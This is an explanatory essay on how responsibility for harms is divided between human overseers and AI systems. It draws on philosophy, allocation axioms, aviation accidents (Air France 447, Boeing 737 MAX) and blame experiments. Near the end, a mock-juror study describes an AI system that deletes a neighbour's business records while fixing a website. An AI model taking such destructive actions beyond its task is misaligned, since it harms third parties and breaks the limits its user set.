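# Dividing responsibility between human overseers and AI systems: axioms, law and incentives

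## What is being divided when a person and an AI system decide together?

AI systems read medical scans, steer cars and screen job applicants while people check, approve or override their outputs. When a joint decision causes harm, a court, insurer, employer or regulator has to decide how much responsibility falls on the person supervising the system and how much on those who built and deployed it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about how several people share responsibility for one outcome. Computer scientists have added formal rules, some borrowed from game theory, for calculating each party's share.

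An *overseer* is the person who monitors, approves or can override an AI system, such as a pilot, driver, clinician or reviewer. The *maker* is the company that designs the system and its interface, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital. The *AI side* means the system together with the maker and deployer who answer for its share.

### One missed haemorrhage

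*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from radiology. An AI tool analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding) in each scan. A radiologist reviews the tool's output, interprets the images and decides what to do. Suppose the tool gives a low probability to a scan that shows a small bleed. The radiologist has forty scans waiting, looks briefly, agrees with the tool and sends the patient home. By morning the patient has permanent brain damage.

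"Who is responsible?" runs together at least four questions about this case.

One thing being divided is causal responsibility, which depends on whose conduct made a difference. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) distinguishes joint causation, where each contribution was necessary and the contributions sufficed only together, from symmetric overdetermination, where each would have sufficed alone, as when two assassins simultaneously fire fatal bullets. If a proper look would have revealed the bleed, the hospital case is joint causation, since either a correct score or a careful reading would have saved the patient. Identifying the type of causation still does not give each party a numerical share. Kiener reports a result from the philosopher Sara Bernstein that if causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes more in the overdetermined killing than in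 one that requires both bullets. If it means making a difference, each contributes less in the overdetermined killing, because the victim would have died even if one assassin had not fired.

Moral blame, by contrast, concerns whether resentment or censure would be fair. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish it from the milder notion of answerability, the obligation to explain and justify what one did. The radiologist is answerable to the patient. She might justify herself by denying the fault (no competent reader would have seen the bleed), or excuse herself by admitting the fault but denying that blame is fair (the reading was poor, but the hospital had kept her on shift for fourteen hours). Blame may be fair only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

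Legal liability determines who must pay or face punishment, and it does not always match blame. Under strict liability, a person owes compensation because of what she did, regardless of her state of mind or how careful she was, so the hospital may owe money for an accident that was nobody's fault. Conversely, the radiologist may deserve blame but pay nothing because her employer's insurer pays. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, adds a moral duty to compensate, which can exist where the law imposes none.

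Finally, there is forward-looking duty, which exists before anything goes wrong. Baum and colleagues describe it as an obligation, attached to a role, to guard against a type of harm. The radiologist must read scans with care, the hospital must assign a competent overseer, and the maker must ship a system that a person can oversee. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, Baum and colleagues hold that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what they had a duty to guard against. These duties therefore determine who is included when responsibility is divided.

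Only some of these can be divided into shares, as money can. If damages are 100 and one party pays 60, 40 remain. But the hospital's duty to assign a competent reader does not shrink because the maker also has duties. Kiener endorses Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not a pie. Each of the two assassins is fully responsible for the death, though neither is solely responsible, and a third assassin would not reduce the guilt of the other two. Kiener holds that answerability is all or nothing, although the strength of the obligation to answer may vary, as may blame and liability. Baum and colleagues take the same view and treat compensation as a separate question, which their account does not settle.

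This good objection limits what a percentage can mean. A radiologist who must bear 30% of a loss still owes the patient a full explanation. A formal rule is easiest to justify when it divides a loss. Reading its output as a division of blame requires a further argument that blame also adds up to a fixed total.

### Four ways to share a decision

How much an overseer can contribute depends on her role in the process. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) mainly distinguishes between a person who acts as a "gate", whose contribution the process needs to reach a decision, and a person who acts as a "switch", who can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

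When an AI system advises, its advice takes effect only if a person acts on it. A judge who receives a risk score for a defendant, for example, weighs it alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case before deciding. A person's decision is also required when the system proposes each step and waits for approval, but she may form very little of the judgment herself. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without reading it is causally necessary for every output but oversees none of them. A rule based only on but-for causes, meaning acts without which the harm would not have happened, therefore can't distinguish this person from one who reviews each step carefully.

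When a person monitors an AI system with the power to override it, the system acts unless the person intervenes, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. On a widely used scale of automation, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the overseer's causal role changes in kind between these two levels. An overseer who watches and does nothing makes no difference to that output, though her presence may mean that a bad one would have been stopped. Her contribution to a harm is then an omission, and measuring it requires estimating what she would have achieved by acting. Sometimes she would have achieved nothing, as with automatic emergency braking, which is over before a driver could override it.

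In the remaining arrangement, the AI system escalates only some cases to a human. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) models a system that decides alone when it is confident and flags the case for a human reviewer when it is not. The paper assigns responsibility for a bad outcome by comparing it with what would have happened if a human had decided every case. If the human would have avoided the error, responsibility goes to the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism. If the human would also have erred, responsibility goes to the human when the AI flagged the case, and to the AI and the designer when it did not.

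Escalation matters more as AI systems act for longer without supervision. Baum and colleagues consider an AI agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so the researcher specifies beforehand that it must hand a matter back when it is too uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high, or its conduct drifts over many small decisions. The overseer's decisive act may then be setting these conditions, weeks before any harm occurs. Many systems also mix the arrangements. A car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route unless the driver objects.

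### Who stands behind the AI's share

Someone must bear each share of responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a machine can bear responsibility only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that others would find morally compelling. In his view, dismantling a machine or docking its hypothetical wages would not count as punishment without that capacity. In practice, if a court assigned 70 of a loss of 100 to software that owns nothing, the patient would not recover that 70.

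Most writers therefore look to the people and companies behind the system. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) hold that any appropriate blame for a machine's harm falls indirectly on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. Baum and Laux take two roles from the European Union's AI Act: the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. These roles correspond closely to maker and deployer. This assignment also matches who had control. The maker chose how reliable the tool had to be before sale and what the radiologist would see on the screen, and the hospital chose how many scans she had to read in an hour. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, unusually, hold the AI itself responsible, along with the designer of the flagging mechanism.

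### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that the AI side's share can justly fall on anyone. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the device will do. An operator who uses the machine as specified is responsible for the results, and the manufacturer remains responsible for defects. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would learn. Matthias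 concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can justly be held responsible.

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender. The programmers may have disclosed this risk, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer's order did not determine the target. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to an officer who is blamed for something beyond their control. The officer's predicament resembles what Madeleine Elish later named a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

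Matthias and Sparrow both considered adding a human overseer. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsies and, in a footnote, calls it the "trivial solution" to have a human expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility. He rejects it because the program was meant for places with no expert, and would not be needed if every machine could have an expert beside it. His reasoning no longer fits practice, since experts and diagnostic tools now work side by side and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Sparrow accepts that human approval would avoid the problem for a time, but expects the speed of combat to push people out. His example of a fighter pilot also applies to the radiologist. The pilot may have the last word on firing and still depend on icons that an AI has drawn, including the label "friend" or "foe". If the label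 is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot's final say makes the pilot responsible.

Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case where nobody can justly be blamed for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. He describes an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not predict or control the vehicle's behaviour, but she is plainly to blame because she was negligent. She would be even more clearly to blame if she had been reckless or malicious. Gaps can therefore arise only where everyone took due care, and Königs finds that those who believe in such gaps have not identified conduct that would be blameless with an autonomous system but blameworthy with a conventional machine. He also argues that any gaps that do occur need not worry us much. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus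 "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap at all, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of entity.

Königs's test rules out the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses everyone. Nobody might still be responsible when the maker, deployer and overseer were all careful but an error got past them. It is doubtful that this differs from an ordinary accident. Matthias himself says that when a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The test also shifts the argument to what counts as care. A brief look at a scan may be careless in a quiet department but the most that anyone could manage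 in a crowded one.

The dispute is about blame, but a loss, unlike blame, always falls on someone. If neither the radiologist nor the AI side pays, the patient bears the whole cost. Any part of a loss that a division rule leaves unassigned therefore stays with the victim.

### Allocation rules and axioms

An *allocation rule* is a function that takes a description of what happened, including what would have happened had the parties acted otherwise, and gives each party a share. One poor rule makes the overseer bear the whole loss in every case. Another splits the loss equally among all who were careless. The best-known rule in the formal literature is the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution over all the orders in which the parties could be added.

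An *axiom* is a property that a rule must have in every case. Full allocation requires the shares to add up to the whole loss. Symmetry requires parties with identical contributions to receive identical shares. Königs's test can also become an axiom, requiring the rule to hold at least one party responsible whenever somebody was careless.

An axiom covers cases nobody has thought of, and makers and overseers can know it before they act. Judging rules by whether their verdicts on examples feel right is less reliable, because people disagree about the examples, and hindsight or sympathy for whichever party is present can sway a verdict reached after an injury. Two rules may also agree on every case tried so far and differ on the next. Axioms help show what accepting a plausible verdict commits one to. For example, under the rule from Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, the designer of the flagging mechanism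 shares responsibility for an unflagged error even when neither the human nor the AI could have handled the case, so that a flag would have changed nothing. They defend this on the ground that an AI should always consider asking for help. But this verdict conflicts with the null-party axiom, which assigns no responsibility to a party whose conduct made no difference to any group, so one must give up either the verdict or the axiom.

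Axioms can also conflict. Kiener relies on Individualism, the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's principle that a person's degree of responsibility depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. If two assassins each fire a bullet that would have killed on its own, and total responsibility is 100, full allocation and symmetry give each assassin 50. With a third such assassin, they give each 33⅓. But nothing has changed about the first assassin, the death or the relation between them, so Individualism keeps the first assassin's share at 50. No rule satisfies all three axioms, so the dispute over whether responsibility is a fixed total is a choice between them.

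A bad enough result in a single case is a reason to drop an axiom, since axioms are not self-evident truths. Some attractive principles also do not yield numbers. Under Bernstein's Proportionality, for example, responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but it is unclear how to measure that contribution.

### An error, a lapse and a loss of 100

We can compare rules by applying them to the same small example. An AI system makes an error, an overseer who is not paying full attention misses it, and the result is a loss of 100. There would have been no loss if the AI system had been right. If the overseer had paid full attention, the interface would have allowed a 30% chance of catching the error, which would also have prevented the whole loss.

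Gaube and colleagues observe that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, on the overseer's ability and on whether the available interventions work. The 30% figure therefore describes what full attention could have achieved with this screen, which the maker designed, and not how inattentive the overseer was. The facts also don't establish whether the maker was careless, since even a well-built system sometimes errs.

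Correct conduct by the AI system alone would have avoided a loss of 100, and full attention by the overseer alone would have avoided 30 on average. Together they would still have avoided 100, because the overseer would have prevented part of the same loss. The separate figures add up to 130, which is 30 more than there is to divide.

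## What is a moral crumple zone, and do aviation accidents bear it out?

In the example of the loss of 100, even a fully attentive overseer could avoid only 30 on average with the interface she had. If colleagues, newspapers and investigators still treat the whole accident as her mistake, she is what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, called a moral crumple zone. Much of Elish's evidence comes from aviation, where people have supervised automatic controls for over a century.

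### Elish's thesis

The front of a car crumples in a collision to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can end up protecting the machine in a similar way, by absorbing the blame for an accident. In her account, automation spreads control over an outcome across the operator, the software and the people who designed, managed and regulated both, but blame concentrates on the nearest operator. This protects the technology's reputation, because people who blame an accident on the operator see no reason to doubt the machine.

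In Elish's account, a person can become a moral crumple zone without anyone choosing a scapegoat, because the official definition of failure can be enough to shift blame onto them. Certification rules, for instance, treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover itself is the problem, no certificate covers it, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

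She does not deny that operators make mistakes. At Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the core, and the press blamed human error. But a valve had jammed open and the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators were acting on wrong information.

Elish's definition mentions legal as well as moral responsibility, but her article examines how the American press and public assign blame and leaves theories of liability aside. She had earlier argued that autopilots had escaped accountability in law as well as in public opinion, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*, a summary of a 2016 conference paper. The article's narrower claim still matters to lawyers because, as Elish points out, public beliefs about fault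 can end up in official reports, and people who think an accident was their own fault may never use their legal rights.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its software showed that no dose had been delivered when one had. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. She therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. Her comparison suggests that operators are most exposed to blame when they could see that something was wrong and appeared able to fix it.

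### Autopilots in court

*Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) examined how American courts treated autopilots. It found that liability mostly did not shift to the companies that built them, despite early confidence in the technology. Newspapers were promising "foolproof" aircraft by 1916, and in 1947 a US military plane crossed the Atlantic under automatic control while most of its crew, according to *Time* magazine, played cards and read books.

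A federal rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish and Hwang find that courts have consistently treated the rule as settling who is liable, whether the pilot uses the autopilot, leaves it off, misuses it or acts on false information from it. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulent wake of an airliner, and the court attributed the crash to the pilot's decision to fly without the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiffs argued that an airliner's crew had switched off the autopilot by accident because the switch had no guard. The autopilot's maker, Bendix, won because its manual warned of this danger.

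Manufacturers sometimes lose in court. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Piper Aircraft in a case with evidence that an autopilot had malfunctioned just when the pilot needed to disengage it. But such evidence seldom survives a crash, and aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs had very rarely won against autopilot makers in recent years.

These cases prove less than the paper's title suggests. The pilot in *Klein* had full control and declined help, so the case is better evidence that the court trusted automation than that it blamed someone for what automation did. The party that pays is also often an airline, a deployer with insurance and lawyers. When an autopilot fault threw an American Airlines plane into a violent manoeuvre and injured a passenger, a California appeals court required the airline to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The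 cases show more clearly that makers avoid liability than that individual pilots bear it.

Elish and Hwang also found assumptions about pilots in the rules for designing autopilots. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allows for a delay between when a pilot recognises a malfunction and when the pilot begins to correct it. This delay is three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second in manoeuvres and on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either number. The guidance is for small aeroplanes, but makers of large ones also assume a human response and rely on it when they judge whether a design is safe.

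A maker can miss most of the danger if it overestimates how many errors the overseer will catch. In the earlier example, a maker that expects the overseer to catch nine errors in ten will predict an average loss of 10 per error. If even a fully attentive overseer catches only three in ten, the true average is 70. The maker's wrong estimate accounts for the extra 60, yet each of those accidents will look afterwards as though the overseer failed to step in.

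### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received inconsistent speeds, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". Under normal law, the computers override any command that would put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings meet the air at so steep an angle that they lose lift. Alternate law does not have this protection.

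One copilot pulled his control stick back and the aircraft climbed. A synthetic voice called "STALL". A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it. Elish reports that the angle between the wings and the oncoming air reached 23 degrees, when it should have been about 3 and a stall occurs at around 10. The other copilot tried to take over and pushed his stick forward while the first pulled back. Neither could feel through the Airbus sticks what the other was doing.

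The stall warning made things worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and the aircraft stayed stalled. When the angle of attack had reached about 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Raising the nose silenced it. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the probes froze.

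The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its *Final Report* (2012) three years later. The BEA investigates only to improve safety and leaves blame to the courts. It traced the crash to the inconsistent airspeeds and then to "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The report also covered training, cockpit communication and the aircraft's feedback to its crew. Elish found that American news outlets still led with the pilots. A typical CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the probes. AVweb dates the start of those modifications to 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator had confirmed how serious the failure was but had decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

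The press coverage fits the thesis well, but the claim about control fits less easily. Elish herself says that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall, and alternate law had given them more direct control than usual. She argues that they were badly prepared to use it. The two copilots had spent most of their careers monitoring Airbus computers, and pilots who rarely fly by hand lose the skill. The crew had control in the sense that they could move the aircraft, but they had much less of it if control also requires practice and instruments that make sense. The charge that people misplaced the blame depends on this stricter meaning.

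### The manslaughter case in France

French investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash in 2019, but an appeals panel sent it to trial in 2021. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" between their errors and the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors appealed. After a second trial in the autumn of 2025, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026. It fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

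The court's summary of the faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), explains what each company should have done. Airbus could have made the cockpit display show the crew the source of the failure within seconds. It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure that would have let the crew respond properly. It had rated the probe failure "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have grounded the aircraft, and it was slow to warn airlines. Air France had not trained its crews for this failure, and had made too little use of the reports its own pilots filed after similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

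The court found that each of these faults contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. It rejected outright the defence argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This seems inconsistent with the finding of indirect contribution, since a company that contributed indirectly is normally one cause among several. The two findings may be compatible, because the court reasoned that Air France's failures had prevented the pilots from reacting properly. On that view, the crew's errors were real but resulted from the companies' errors, so they were not a separate cause.

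The press coverage therefore presented the pilots as the cause of the crash, while the appeal left them with no share of the responsibility. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that Danièle Lamy, who leads the victims' association and whose son died on the flight, said the pilots had been "rehabilitated". That took seventeen years and may be reversed, since Air France and Airbus (2026) both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. The conviction also cost the companies little, as each earns the amount of its fine in a few minutes.

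### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the aircraft feel like its predecessors. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) became too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors to measure this angle. If the pilots countered MCAS, it could act again a few seconds later.

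On 29 October 2018, the sensor MCAS was using on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain pulled it back up more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

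Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots facing such a fault would recognise the unwanted movement as a familiar problem, a runaway stabiliser, and begin to correct it within about four seconds. In 2020 investigators for a US House of Representatives committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The simulator tests behind the assessment had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The accident crews had to work out what was happening while the control column shook and warnings indicated that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

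Early blame fell partly on these crews. Boeing's statement on the preliminary Lion Air findings, in November 2018, focused on whether the pilots had followed the runaway stabiliser procedure. After the second crash, its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said that in some cases pilots had not completely followed the procedures. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transport committee, told a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the situation. There was some evidence for blaming the crews. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the stabiliser motor with the help of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

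The Indonesian investigators weighed the causes differently in their final report of October 2019. They listed nine contributing factors, beginning with Boeing's assumptions about how a crew would respond. These assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. They were also the reason for accepting a single sensor, since a design can tolerate a false reading if the pilot will always correct the result. The accident crew's failure to manage the emergency together was on the list too, alongside missing information about MCAS, a sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and incomplete notes from the previous flight's crew.

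A month earlier, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had addressed the assumption in seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess every case in which the safety of the MAX depended on pilots responding immediately and correctly, this time accounting for all the alarms that would sound at once. It also asked for the same review of other airliners and for better ways to test how pilots respond. This means the maker has to measure how pilots react, and if it only assumes they will react correctly, it can't blame them alone when they don't.

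In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The case never went to trial. Boeing broke the terms of a first agreement, a judge did not approve a plea deal, and in November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge at the government's request. In return, Fortune (2025) reports, Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Some of the families challenged the dismissal and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's opinion, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), says in passing that the crashes were caused by the pilots' "unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS. The judges thus described the cause as something the pilots lacked, even though the case was about what Boeing hid from its regulator.

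Boeing settled most of the families' civil claims. Juries decided two others in 2026, awarding $49.5 million in May and $29 million in August, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*. The second award went to the widow of Mick Ryan, a United Nations worker. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash feels vindicated* (Finn, 2026) reports that she heard Boeing accept 100% of the responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, for the first time in a public courtroom.

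### First blame and final bills

Elish's thesis best fits what companies, politicians and the press said about the accidents. Boeing and Graves pointed to the MAX pilots before investigators had finished examining the design. In 2012, American headlines about Air France 447 focused on the pilots, although the BEA's report also covered training and the feedback from the aircraft. Although headlines and company statements are a rough guide to what people believe, they fit the pattern she describes. Psychologists have measured blame more directly with invented accidents.

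The thesis fits the official findings and the compensation less well. The BEA's account focused on the crew, but the Indonesian report gave most of its space to other causes. No court made a pilot pay for either disaster. Air France gave families €17,500 per victim in 2009, and Boeing has paid far more. If the thesis also claims that human operators bear the legal penalties, it fails for these accidents. One reason, which has little to do with fairness, is that a dead pilot's estate could not cover losses on this scale, so families sue companies.

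The evidence is also mixed for the claim that blaming the operator protects the technology. Insurance Journal reports that the Air France crash led to no major technical changes, although it affected pilot training and the use of airspeed sensors. The MAX, however, was not protected, as regulators grounded it worldwide within days of the second crash and the American ban lasted twenty months.

Repetition is probably the main difference. It is much harder to believe that the crew was unusually poor after two crashes in five months, with different airlines and the same software, than after one. The Therac-25 fits this pattern, with six accidents on one type of machine. If that is right, overseers are most exposed to blame when a failure is rare or when nobody connects one case with the next. A radiologist who misses a bleed after a misleading score may never learn that forty others did the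 same. A safety driver in a test car is exposed for a similar reason. Elish mentions the one whom police singled out after an Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Large payments by manufacturers don't establish how much responsibility each party deserved. When Boeing accepts 100% of the responsibility, it accepts a duty to compensate passengers' families, who had no part in the crash, but it doesn't assess what the pilots could have done. The earlier Lion Air crew saved the same aircraft, and experts told the French court that Flight 447 was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. A rule that assigns these pilots no responsibility therefore can't be justified by the null-party axiom, which covers only those whose conduct made no difference. It needs another reason, such as the French court's view that the companies had caused the pilots' mistakes.

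Elish says that people misattribute responsibility, which implies that a correct attribution exists, but she does not say how to find it. We can still tell that a rule is flawed if it would hold an operator responsible whatever she did, a situation that formal writers call unavoidable responsibility. The pilots of Flight 447 were not in that situation, because lowering the nose and holding it there would have saved the aircraft. Whether they took too much blame depends on how large their share should have been, given how little in the cockpit or their training pointed them to that action.

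## Whom do people blame when a human and a machine both err?

Psychologists use invented accidents to test whether people blame an operator more when the other party is a machine, because real accidents differ in too many other ways to show this. They keep the errors the same and change only whether a human or a machine made them.

### Two drivers and a pedestrian

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes cars with a main driver, who steers, and a backup driver, who watches and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. In one scenario, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup driver swerves and kills a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup driver does nothing, so both have erred. In the first of three studies, 786 Americans recruited online rated from 0 to 100 how much blame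 each driver deserved and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the paper combines them.

When only the backup driver erred, people blamed humans and machines about equally, with averages of 87 for humans and 84 for machines in the cars they shared. When both drivers erred, the human averaged 73 to 78 and the machine only 53 to 57. A machine that erred as main driver averaged 68 if the backup was another machine but 57 if it was a human, although the machine's error was the same. Sharing the car with a machine did not lower the blame on humans, who averaged about 74 when both drivers were human.

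A second study, with 779 people, found the same pattern. In the third, the car had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and the difference disappeared, so the finding may hold only for clear mistakes. In the second study, passengers in a fully autonomous car averaged about 30 on the scale even though they had no control over the car, which gives a baseline for reading the other scores.

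By contrast, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. Their study compared an automated vehicle with a person driving a car, whereas Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the machine less when it shared the error with a human.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people excuse a driver who could do little to prevent a crash. In their study, 250 people with driving licences read about Robyn, whose car drives itself without trouble for a long time and then suddenly signals Robyn to take over. Robyn fails and the car crashes. In some versions Robyn had been watching the road, and in others choosing a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

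Participants rated the driver, Robyn, about 31 points less aware of the situation on a 100-point scale, and less able to take control, when Robyn was distracted. Yet they held the distracted Robyn about 10 points more responsible, and their ratings of Robyn's ability had no measurable effect on this judgment. It made no difference whether Robyn had chosen the distraction or drifted into it. Participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than Robyn, and the manufacturer about 56 points less.

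This evidence is weaker than it looks, because distraction may increase blame as a fault and reduce it as a handicap, and the two effects may cancel out. The case in which Robyn was attentive avoids this problem, and participants mainly blamed the driver there too. In many comments, they said that anyone who uses such a car has agreed to supervise it. Of the 250 participants, 201 had never or rarely driven a partially automated car.

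### Bail, hiring and emergency care

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with about 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. In the first, an AI program or a second human judge advised the judge who decided. In the second, the program or a human judge made the decision. Participants blamed the AI and the human to a similar degree for bad outcomes, but they gave the human more forward-looking responsibility, such as the duty to protect the defendant's rights. Each participant rated only one party to a decision, so the experiments do not show how people divide blame between two parties who both err.

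In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) studied what makes people blame an AI system. Across three studies, 1,153 people read about a system that rejected a job applicant or made an emergency patient wait, then rated how much they blamed the system, its maker and the organisation that deployed it. When the system gave a discriminatory reason, such as the patient's sex, people blamed the maker and deployer more, but they didn't blame the system more. When the patient died, blame for the deployer rose most.

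How much participants blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought a machine could be blamed at all. Other things equal, the 417 people whose comments pointed to the machine's own role rated its blame about 1.8 points higher on a scale from 0 to 6, and the 174 who rejected the idea of blaming a machine rated it about 1.4 points lower. People who blamed the machine also blamed its maker slightly more than others did. But participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

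### Taking the AI off the verdict form

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the percentages must add up to 100. An AI system cannot be assigned a share because it is not a legal person. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors reassign the fault they would have given the AI.

In one study, 199 Americans, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were trained to apply three tests of fault: whether the party lacked reasonable care, whether the harm would probably not have happened without that party's conduct, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Each mock juror then judged two of four cases, each involving a loss of $100,000. In one case, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system to get feedback. The system learns passages from it and reproduces them for strangers, and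 the friend loses a book deal. In another, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from a server they share.

The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the user who gave the AI its task, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI itself. The user is only roughly comparable to an overseer, since the user's fault in these cases is mostly careless use rather than failing to catch an error.

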